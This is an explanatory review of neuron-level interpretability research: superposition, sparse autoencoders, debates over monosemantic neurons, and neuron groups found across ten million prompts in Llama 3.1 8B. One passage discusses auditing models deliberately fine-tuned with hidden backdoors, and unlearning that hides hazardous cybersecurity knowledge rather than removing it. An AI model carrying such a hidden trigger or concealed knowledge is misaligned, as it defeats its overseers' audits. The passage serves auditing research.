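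On new prompts and random seeds, the edits reduced loops from 46 to 12 in 384 answers across four models. In the E4B model, the edit removed three of 430,080 neurons and worked better than random edits of the same kind in the same layer. The selected edits had no clear advantage over random ones in the 26-billion-parameter model, or in the smallest model when it reasoned before answering.

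## Whether one neuron carries one concept

Attribution scores only estimate how much a neuron contributes to an output, so they don't depend on the neuron having one meaning. But researchers usually go on to describe the neurons that score highly, and names like "hallucination neuron" suggest that each has one meaning. Since about 2020, much of the field has doubted that single neurons have meanings anyone could describe.

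### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. One in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

Neurons that respond to more than one concept are easy to mislabel. Researchers usually describe a neuron by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common. A neuron that responds to both chess and divorce would look like a chess neuron in a collection of sports reports and a divorce neuron in a collection of court rulings. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that a neuron's apparent meaning in BERT changed with the dataset. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and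 Dunlap, 2026) lists this result among the findings that turned researchers away from studying neurons.

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. For example, two neurons could represent five concepts. If the two activations are coordinates in a plane, the concepts can be five arrows of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart. A later layer can detect a concept by taking the dot product of the activations with that concept's arrow. When one concept is present, its own dot product is the largest, at 1, while the others are 0.31 or −0.81. If the first arrow lies along the first neuron's axis, that neuron responds to all five concepts, with an activation of 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 or 0.31 depending on the concept.

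The arrangement fails when concepts occur together. If the first and third are both present, their arrows add up to a shorter arrow that points in exactly the same direction as the second. The dot product is then 0.62 for the second concept, which is absent, and 0.19 for each of the two that are present. Superposition therefore suits concepts that are rarely active at the same time.

Experiments in *Toy Models of Superposition* showed that small networks learn such arrangements, and suggested that large ones may too. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a tiny network had to represent 400 features of its input with 30 neurons.

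A network can have polysemantic neurons without using superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways such neurons can arise. In one of them, there are no more concepts than neurons, but the concepts lie along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. For example, two concepts could correspond to activations of (1, 1) and (1, −1) in a pair of neurons. Each neuron then responds to both concepts, although the concepts never interfere with each other.

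### Sparse autoencoders and their faults

If concepts are directions and not single neurons, researchers have to find the directions before they can attribute anything to them. This is the purpose of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). In a common design, the autoencoder turns a vector of activations $x$ into a long list of feature strengths $f_i$, then tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$f_i = \max(0,\; u_i\cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat x = c + \sum_i f_i\,d_i .$$

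Each feature has its own direction $d_i$, and there are usually many more features than entries in $x$. Training chooses the directions and the other constants to minimise

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i .$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second pushes most feature strengths to zero, so each input activates only a few features. In the example with two neurons, a successful autoencoder would learn five features, one for each arrow.

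Real autoencoders leave part of $x$ unexplained. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much a model's predictions worsen when its residual stream at one layer is replaced with the best autoencoder reconstruction then available. The predictions usually became about as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Tracing a circuit through several layers requires several autoencoders, which may worsen the predictions further. Later autoencoders may do better, but any error they leave is part of the model's computation that no feature accounts for.

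The features also depend on the autoencoder's size. A larger autoencoder often splits a feature into several narrower ones, for instance a feature for dogs into features for different breeds. The number of concepts it finds therefore depends partly on the size the researcher chooses.

Features that look meaningful do not by themselves show that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that autoencoders can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Feature attribution, probes and even causal analyses have the same weakness, so meanings found in neurons call for equal caution.

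Arora and colleagues found circuits of neurons for grammatical agreement that were as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder features, which also removed one of the main advantages of autoencoders over neurons.

### What makes neurons fire

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, had helped find some of that evidence. In one early example, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, where later neurons could recover it. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata also found that a neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both have.

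Cammarata attributes the difficulty of interpreting neurons in InceptionV1's late layers to the model's architecture. At first, almost none of the neurons in the last layer seemed interpretable. After changes to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, Cammarata could easily interpret 99% to 100% of them.

For most of the remaining cases, Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron grows offshoots during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step has a reason, but the results might seem unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron.

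This explanation makes it harder to tell when a neuron does not carry a single concept. A chain of small steps can connect almost any two concepts, so finding a connection after seeing what a neuron responds to is weak evidence that it carries only one. A better test would be to predict the next offshoot before it appears, or to check whether the V-shape neuron responds to other V shapes.

Cammarata's figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B and count each neuron's positive and negative activations, its two "poles", separately. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% had two related jobs. Cammarata did not yet understand the other 2% to 4%. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

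A neuron can have one clear job at each pole, and those two jobs can be unrelated, so the 90% figure does not mean that 90% of neurons have one meaning. Cammarata also warns that the share depends on how many weak activations the audit includes and on what counts as one thing. The Titanic neuron, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a Goodfire paper that Cammarata co-authored, reports more systematic tests on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, and the experts its router chooses for each token have a total of 4,096 neurons in each layer. When the researchers kept the 320 strongest activations on each token and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

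Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next token. If it started at 2.00, a rise of 2.9% would lower the typical probability from about 13.5% to 12.8%. Bushnaq warns that a small change in loss can correspond to a large difference in training computation. A different set of neurons survives on each token, so the test also doesn't mean that 92% of the neurons are useless.

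Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons activate each neuron and which later neurons use its output. They grouped the contexts in which a neuron has a similar role into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for an overwhelming share of their effect. A second mode can be easy to overlook. For example, a Colorado neuron also has a rare mode for tornadoes. The tracing relies partly on attribution, so the analysis could miss a mode if attribution misses a connection.

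AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. Another model used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron would fire in a given passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

Random text is an easy comparison because a description can pass even if it is too broad. For a neuron that fires on passages about Colorado, the description "places in the western United States" would separate most of those passages from random ones, but it would wrongly include passages about Utah. A judge with 95% accuracy can also produce many false alarms when a neuron fires rarely. Suppose the neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time whether or not it fires. In 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than 2% of the flagged passages would activate the neuron.

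In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues had a model simulate a neuron's activations token by token from its description. Replacing the neuron's strong activations with the simulated ones undid 73% of the ablation damage that a simulation could have undone. They also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify something that activates the neurons, but not that they cover everything that does.

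All these results are strongest for extreme activations. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and the descriptions were also most precise in those ranges.

### What neurons write

Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, looked mainly at what each neuron adds to the residual stream. Their best example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which adds "John" both when the answer is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. Judging by the text that activates it, the neuron seems to combine computer security with the Bible, but its output has the same meaning in both cases.

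This neuron's gate opens only when its activation is negative, so the neuron subtracts its output vector. Someone who interpreted the neuron by the tokens that vector promotes would get its effect backwards.

Its automated description doesn't mention "John" either. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced descriptions of this kind and released one for every neuron in this model. On automated metrics, they were about as good as a human expert's. But they describe when a neuron activates, and even an accurate one can leave out what the neuron contributes.

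In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is strong evidence against the idea that most output vectors are arbitrary mixtures. A neuron could still have two meanings, because it can add its output vector on one prompt and subtract it on another. These two contributions could mean different things and would never occur at once.

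Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This answers another objection to neurons, that each layer might represent concepts differently.

Shone and Dunlap's results on facts are less favourable to the original idea of knowledge neurons. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, whereas Dai and colleagues' procedure had returned about four per fact. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap conclude that people can still interpret how the model recalls it. The strength of this evidence depends on how strictly they judged "related" and how often neurons from a different fact would have passed the same test.

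The "John" neuron also suggests how a model can represent more facts than it has neurons without superposition. Chen and colleagues argued that facts must share neurons because there are so many facts. But two facts that share a "John" neuron are related through "John", and each could be represented by that neuron combined with a different set of others. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, which can form more than 100 billion pairs.

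Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, reached a similar view from theory. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where compression is needed much more. In Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, all the neurons write to a vector with only 4,096 entries. Linsefors argues that superposition in the neurons as well would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worth it. Linsefors also cites a Goodfire method for splitting a model's MLP weights into components, which yielded fewer active components than neurons.

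This argument concerns well-trained models that are close to full capacity. Even if it is right, it doesn't follow that each neuron has a meaning people would recognise. A network can avoid superposition and still have polysemantic neurons, as in the example with activations of (1, 1) and (1, −1).

### Larger models and unfamiliar text

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study measured how many neurons had to be kept on each token when each model's loss was allowed to rise by 2.9%.

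In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about 20 times as many.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
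|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers are consistent with the agreement circuit of about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. That circuit had to reproduce only the difference between two verb forms, with every other neuron set to its average, while the neurons in the table have to support everything the model predicts, with the rest set to zero. A person could perhaps read 200 neuron descriptions, but not 286,000 for every token.

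The 23-model study also recalculated the result for the model that Tigges and colleagues used. This model has a shared expert that processes every token, in addition to the experts that the router chooses, and the original test left the shared expert untouched. With the shared expert included, the model needed about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowered that share to 12%. The model is still sparse by this measure, but less so than originally reported.

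The router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. If an expert receives mostly tokens of one kind, its neurons' strongest activations will fall on a few distinct tokens even if the neurons are not selective. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's grouping of tokens with one from K-means, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The same may not be true of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token the router receives.

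None of these measurements shows how many meanings a neuron has. A model could use only a few neurons per token even if some are polysemantic, or it could use many neurons that each have a clear function. The follow-up study is meant to test Cammarata's 90% estimate directly.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises another objection, arguing that how much the Goodfire results mean depends on the choice of prompts and documents. Interpretability is most useful when a model does something unexpected, so a description should predict what a neuron does in unfamiliar situations. The post suggests testing on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, tokens that provoke strange behaviour, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes that an explanation should be more informative than just reading the prompt.

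The post reports no experiments, so it gives no evidence that the descriptions fail on such text. But the illusion in BERT is a precedent for this kind of failure, and a test against random text would not reveal the failure if the random text came from the same source as the passages used to write the description. For example, a description of the "John" neuron based only on religious texts could pass every test on religious texts and still fail on other texts.

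*Media Monitor* reports two broader criticisms of Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and says it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Hilton's figure is compatible with clear descriptions for 90% of neuron poles, because knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't explain how hundreds of thousands of neurons together produce an answer.

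### When the score is right and the label is wrong

An attribution score can correctly estimate a neuron's influence even if the neuron is mislabeled, because the calculation doesn't use the label. Suppose the "John" neuron has an activation of −4 when a model names the author of the fourth Gospel, and each unit of positive activation lowers the logit of "John" by 0.5. Because its activation is negative, the neuron raises that logit by 2, and ablating it would remove the increase.

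Someone who had seen only religious examples might call it a Gospel neuron. The score would still be correct, but the label would lead to false predictions. Anyone relying on it would expect ablating the neuron to also affect questions about Matthew and Luke, but not questions about the password cracker, whereas the neuron's output suggests the opposite.

The "India" neurons that Pan and colleagues selected for one actress's citizenship raise the same problem, as does Arora and colleagues' addition neuron, whose description was about years.

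Labels can also fail because they describe a neuron's strongest activations, while its score also depends on the gradient. With a baseline of zero, a neuron with an activation of 0.5 and a gradient of 8 scores 4, while one with an activation of 5 and a gradient of 0.2 scores 1. The first neuron matters more on this prompt, but its label may be based entirely on passages where its activation was ten times as high. Tigges and colleagues' results suggest that strong activations account for most of the influence overall, but not that they do so on every prompt.

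A successful ablation therefore supports the claim that the model uses a neuron, but not the name researchers give it. To test the name, they need to check a prediction that would differ under a rival name, such as whether the neuron also raises "John" in a question about John Lennon. They should also check, as Méloux and colleagues advise, how often the same procedure finds an equally convincing name for something that represents no concept, such as a neuron in a network with random weights.

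### Choosing neurons by meaning

Labels can be useful even when they are incomplete. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) selects neurons by meaning instead of by attribution score. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picks them using the passages that activate them most, their automated descriptions, and an interpretation of their output vectors.

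The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is a good result for a method that needs no labels. It shows that harmful content can be detected from these neurons, but it doesn't show that the model uses them.

Shone and Dunlap steered a model's behaviour with the neurons' output vectors, which worked about as well as directions found by training. Because the vectors weren't optimised for the task, their success is stronger evidence about the neurons than Wang and Veitch's optimised edits at random attention heads were about those heads. It is good evidence that the output vectors have roughly the effects their labels suggest, but it doesn't show that the same neurons normally cause the behaviour.

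Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals. Researchers had deliberately given the fine-tuned models hidden flaws, such as a backdoor, which makes a model behave differently when a trigger appears in the prompt. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour, and fine-tuning seemed to reuse functions that the neurons already had.

They also examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* likewise found that such methods barely change the weights behind a concept. Some methods seemed to work like a backdoor that suppresses answers.

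## Neuron groups found across ten million prompts

Studies of verb agreement, capitals or hallucination start with a behaviour that researchers have chosen, then look for its neurons. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, reversed the order. They searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly score highly on the same prompts, and only then asked what each group does. They call the groups "neuron communities". (Shilov also led the study that confined Spanish to reserved neurons, with different co-authors.)

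The search used ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, plus about 500,000 from smaller collections such as computer code and quiz questions. The tests used another ten million.

### The score for each neuron

For each prompt, Shilov and colleagues take the token $\hat y$ that the model considers most likely to come next and score each neuron at the last position of the prompt:

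$$s = \left|\,n\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat y)}{\partial n}\right| .$$

This is gradient times activation with a baseline of zero, except that it ignores the sign, so a neuron that opposes the prediction can score as high as one that supports it. If $z_j$ is the logit of token $j$, the gradient works out as

$$\frac{\partial \log p(\hat y)}{\partial n} = \big(1-p(\hat y)\big)\left(\frac{\partial z_{\hat y}}{\partial n} - \sum_{j\neq \hat y} \frac{p(j)}{1-p(\hat y)}\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial n}\right).$$

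The score therefore measures a neuron's effect on the gap between the top token's logit and a weighted average of the other tokens' logits. When the model is confident, the factor $1-p(\hat y)$ makes every score small, but the factor is the same for all neurons, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

Shilov and colleagues keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. This avoids comparing scores between layers, but a layer that hardly matters for a prompt still contributes five neurons.

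### A check against 28 addition neurons

To test the score, they used neurons that other researchers had located by a different method. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how the same model answers sums such as "6+8=" and questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They trained a search to find a few directions in the residual stream that carry the answer. Patching only those directions from another prompt should change the model's answer to match that prompt. When they patched from the question about August into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14. It apparently adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, then converts 14 to February.

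The addition happens mainly in the MLP block of layer 18. Feucht and colleagues selected the neurons there whose output vectors lay mostly along the answer directions, and found 28 for plain addition. Each responds periodically to the sum. For example, a neuron with a period of 10 responds similarly to sums of 14 and 24. Other neurons have periods of 2, 5, 20, 50 or 100. Setting all 28 to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting the layer's other 14,308 neurons to zero lowered it only to 86%.

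Shilov and colleagues averaged their score over 256 prompts for each task and listed the top 40 neurons in layer 18:

| Task | Neurons on the earlier list | Found in the top 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 28 | 17 (60.7%) |
| Hours | 26 | 20 (76.9%) |
| Months | 16 | 13 (81.3%) |
| Weekdays | 15 | 14 (93.3%) |

Forty random neurons would include fewer than 0.1 of the 28 on average, so the score does find neurons that the model uses for addition. But at least half of the neurons in each top 40 were not on the earlier list. Some of these may also be addition neurons, because Feucht and colleagues chose their cut-off by eye and think they missed some with long periods. The check also supplied the layer to search and identified which prompts involved addition, so it provides little evidence about whether the rest of the method can find such a group unaided.

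### From scores to groups

Shilov and colleagues next link pairs of neurons that appear in the top five of their layers on the same prompts. Using the raw number of shared prompts would mostly link neurons that score highly everywhere, so they convert each count to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the count expected by chance.

Suppose one neuron appears on 10,000 of the ten million prompts and another on 20,000. They would share 20 prompts by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. If they share 60, the z-score is about 9, which is above the cut-off of 8. Two neurons that each appear on two million prompts would share 400,000 by chance, and sharing 40 more than that would give a z-score of less than 0.1.

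Seventeen neurons appeared on more than 20% of prompts. Shilov and colleagues call them "always on" and remove them from the groups.

To divide the linked neurons into groups, they use a rule from Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011), in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*. It looks for the division that maximises

$$\sum_c \left[e_c - \gamma\,\frac{n_c(n_c-1)}{2}\right],$$

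where $e_c$ is the sum of the links inside group $c$, here the z-scores, and $n_c$ is the number of neurons in it. The constant $\gamma$ is the price of each pair. Take three neurons with links of 300, 200 and 100. At $\gamma = 128$, keeping all three together gives 600 − 384 = 216, which is better than the 172 from keeping only the strongest pair. At $\gamma = 256$, the trio gives −168 and the pair 44, so the third neuron has to leave. Unlike an older rule called modularity, this one doesn't merge small groups just because the network is large.

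The Leiden algorithm (Traag, Waltman and van Eck, 2018, *From Louvain to Leiden*) searches for a good division and guarantees that every group is connected. The earlier Louvain algorithm could leave a group in separate pieces. Shilov and colleagues ran Leiden with six values of $\gamma$ from 32 to 1,024, pooled the results and kept groups of up to 128 neurons.

Two neurons can be linked without working together, for instance if they have separate functions that the same kind of text requires. The causal tests address whether a group does anything as a unit.

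### Three tests on new prompts

The tests compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after an intervention, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $p$ is the original distribution and $q$ the new one,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)} .$$

It is zero if nothing changes and has no upper limit. Roughly, a value of 0.7 means the tokens the model favoured have become half as likely, and a value of 0.2 means they have lost just under a fifth of their probability.

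Each test applies to a set of layers that contain members of the group, and sets activations to zero at the last position only:

- **Necessity:** removing the group's neurons in those layers must change the prediction, with a KL divergence of at least 0.7.
- **Sufficiency:** removing all the other MLP neurons in those layers, except the always-on ones, must leave the prediction nearly intact, with a KL divergence of at most 0.2.
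- **Layer necessity:** removing all the MLP neurons in those layers, except the always-on ones, must change the prediction by at least 0.7.

Without the last test, a group could pass the sufficiency test in layers that the prediction doesn't depend on. The combinations of results show what each test rules out:

| Group removed | Only the group kept | All removed | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
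| Large change | Small change | Large change | The group does these layers' work on this prompt |
| Small change | Small change | Large change | Other neurons can do the same work |
| Large change | Large change | Large change | The group needs other neurons in these layers |
| Large change | Small change | Small change | The group only offsets other neurons in these layers |

Only a group with the first combination passes. "Sufficient" is a weaker claim here than in Arora and colleagues' study of verb agreement, because the earlier positions and all layers outside the tested set still work normally. In that study, every MLP neuron outside the circuit was held at its average value.

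### Six neurons after "an"

One group passed all three tests on 20,339 prompts, and 99.7% of those prompts ended in the article "an". The group is therefore specific to "an", but it may not matter every time "an" occurs. To check this, Shilov and colleagues sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the group had passed the tests on them, and tested the group's six neurons, which are in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14.

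| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Remove all MLP neurons except four always-on ones | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep only the six and the four always-on ones | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The top token's probability averaged 0.57 beforehand. The six layers have 86,016 neurons, so the group and the four always-on neurons can substitute for all the others on most of these prompts. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model normally predicts "essential". With the group removed, it predicts "crucial", which would need "a" instead of "an". Removing the group had little effect on set expressions such as "to give you an example", probably because the earlier words already determine the next one.

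Removing six random neurons changed almost nothing, but random neurons are a weak control, as they were for Dai and colleagues' edits. The sufficiency result is still hard to explain unless the model uses this group, but as in the agreement studies, it isn't evidence that the group stores the information.

### Why removing six neurons can do more damage

Removing nearly all the neurons in the six layers, including the group, changed the prediction less than removing the group alone. This can happen if other neurons in those layers shift the prediction in the opposite direction.

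Suppose the model is choosing between "essential" and "crucial". The six neurons raise the logit of "essential" relative to "crucial" by 5, the other neurons in the layers lower it by 2, and nothing else affects the gap. The normal gap is therefore 3, which gives "essential" a probability of 95%. Removing the six neurons changes the gap to −2 and lowers the probability to 12%, a KL divergence of 1.84. Removing all the neurons in the layers changes the gap to 0 and the probability to 50%, a divergence of 0.50. Keeping only the six gives a gap of 5 and a probability of 99%, a divergence of 0.05.

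Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied opposition of this kind in four chat models as they judged statements true or false. One or two "core" neurons in each model accounted for more than half of its preference for the right verdict. The researchers then varied the core's signal $\lambda$ from 1, its normal value, through 0, where it no longer distinguished true from false, to −1, where it was reversed. They measured how much each of 81 later components, many of them neurons, contributed to the verdict, and fitted a straight line:

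$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda .$$

(This $\gamma$ is unrelated to the one in the grouping rule.) The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 components. It was negative for 52 of them, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights. They picked the components for their links to words such as "true" and "false", so the proportion may differ for other components.

However, counterweights alone don't explain the result for "an". A component with a negative slope opposes the core less as the core's signal weakens, which reduces the damage and looks like self-repair. Removing the six would be worse than removing everything only if some opposition remained once the signal was gone, which corresponds to a negative $b$.

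Another possibility is that zero is a misleading value. If a neuron's activation is 5 after "an" and 1 after "a", setting it to zero puts it below its value after "a", and later neurons may respond as if to an exaggerated "a". Li and Janson call this kind of damage "spoofing". Removing all the neurons in the six layers would silence many of those that respond to the false signal. Replacing the six activations with their values after "a" would help separate these explanations.

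The difference may also be smaller than it looks. The top token's probability fell by an average of 0.38 when nearly all the neurons were removed and 0.42 when only the six were. KL divergence depends heavily on how close to zero a probability falls, so it is higher when a model becomes confident in the wrong word than when it becomes unsure.

### Any one of the six can go

Shilov and colleagues then tested all 64 combinations of the group's six neurons on 100 prompts where the group had passed. They removed the other neurons in the six layers, except the always-on ones. The group has one neuron per layer, so the table identifies each by its layer.

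| Members kept | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| All except 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| 14 only | 0.68 |
| 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer-14 neuron alone produces most of the group's effect, but removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". As in the $\min(1, a+b)$ example, ablating neurons one at a time would miss all six.

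These figures may overstate how dispensable each neuron is in the normal model. If the other neurons in the layers do push the opposite way, removing them gave the group a larger margin than it usually has.

A group can also pass the tests with neurons it barely needs, since the neurons in layers 5 and 14 do almost as well as all six. Larger groups could therefore include neurons that contribute nothing. Other groups have little redundancy. In a seven-neuron group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the average KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

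### What the groups do

The method found thousands of groups. One group of nine neurons determines whether "is" or "are" follows "there", and another of 42 is involved in multiplication, including conversions from kilometres to miles. Two neurons in layer 29 suppress the word "fractions". Removing them after "we could conceivably give" raised the probability of "fractions" from 21% to 74%.

A language model sorted 5,281 of the groups by function. Groups for common phrases such as "each other" made up 42.3% of them, and groups that suppress a particular word made up 19.5%. Grammar groups made up 2.9% of the sorted groups but accounted for 15.3% of the prompts that the sorted groups explained. Groups for retrieval and computation made up 3.7% of the sorted groups and accounted for 2.9% of those prompts. Shilov and colleagues caution that the labels may be wrong or too broad. For most groups,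 the labels are based only on prompts on which the group passed, and the researchers did not run the wider test that they ran for "an".

### Coverage and the comparison of scores

At least one group passed all three tests on 10.3% of the new prompts. The share fell to 8.7% when a single group had to pass in at least four layers, and to 3.3% when it had to pass in at least twelve. Groups of at most 16 neurons passed in at least one layer on 6.7% of prompts.

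Shilov and colleagues call a prompt "explained" if a group can replace the other MLP neurons in a single layer at a single position, so the explanation can be very partial. The figure does not mean that the groups account for 10.3% of what the model computes.

Some groups also pass by luck, because each has many chances. The search tries thousands of groups, and each group on many sets of layers. To estimate this effect, Shilov and colleagues took the groups that had explained at least one prompt and swapped their neurons at random within each layer. They also repeated the whole search with seven other scores. These runs used about a million prompts for the search and 852,263 for the tests:

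| How the neurons were scored | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient, top token | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × gradient, top token | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient, actual next token | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient, margin between the top two tokens | 8.74% |
| Gradient only, top token | 6.31% |
| *Shuffled groups* | *2.91%* |
| Activation × length of output vector | 2.74% |
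| Activation only | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation only | 2.53% |

Every score that used a gradient did much better than the shuffled groups, and every score based only on activations did slightly worse. The shuffled groups are a demanding control because they consist of neurons from successful groups, and a neuron as powerful as the one in the copying group could make almost any group that contains it pass. Even so, almost three of the ten percentage points do not depend on grouping the right neurons together. Shilov and colleagues report no shuffled figure for explanations that span four or twelve layers, where chance successes should be rarer.

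Chang and colleagues' Activations score multiplies activation by the length of the output vector. The comparison supports using gradients, but it does not show which gradient method is best because it did not include integrated gradients or RelP.

### The other 90% of prompts

For many of the remaining prompts, the model may spread the work over too many neurons for any small group to replace them. Shilov and colleagues suggest that training may produce small groups dedicated to frequent tasks that need an exact answer, such as closing a bracket. They did not test this, and frequent tasks are also the easiest for their method to find.

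The method could also miss small groups that exist. The search prompts may contain too few examples of a behaviour, or the score may overlook some of the neurons. A neuron can belong to only one group at each value of $\gamma$, so if it contributes to two groups, one of them will be incomplete. The method also can't find neurons that act at earlier positions, for example when the model processes the numbers in a sum, because both the scores and the tests cover only the last token.

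The tests exclude some real groups. Two groups in the same layers fail the sufficiency test if each produces only half of a behaviour, and they fail the necessity test if either could produce all of it. Because the tests miss such groups and pass some others by chance, coverage of 10.3% is neither an upper limit nor a strict lower limit on how much of the model's behaviour small groups could explain.
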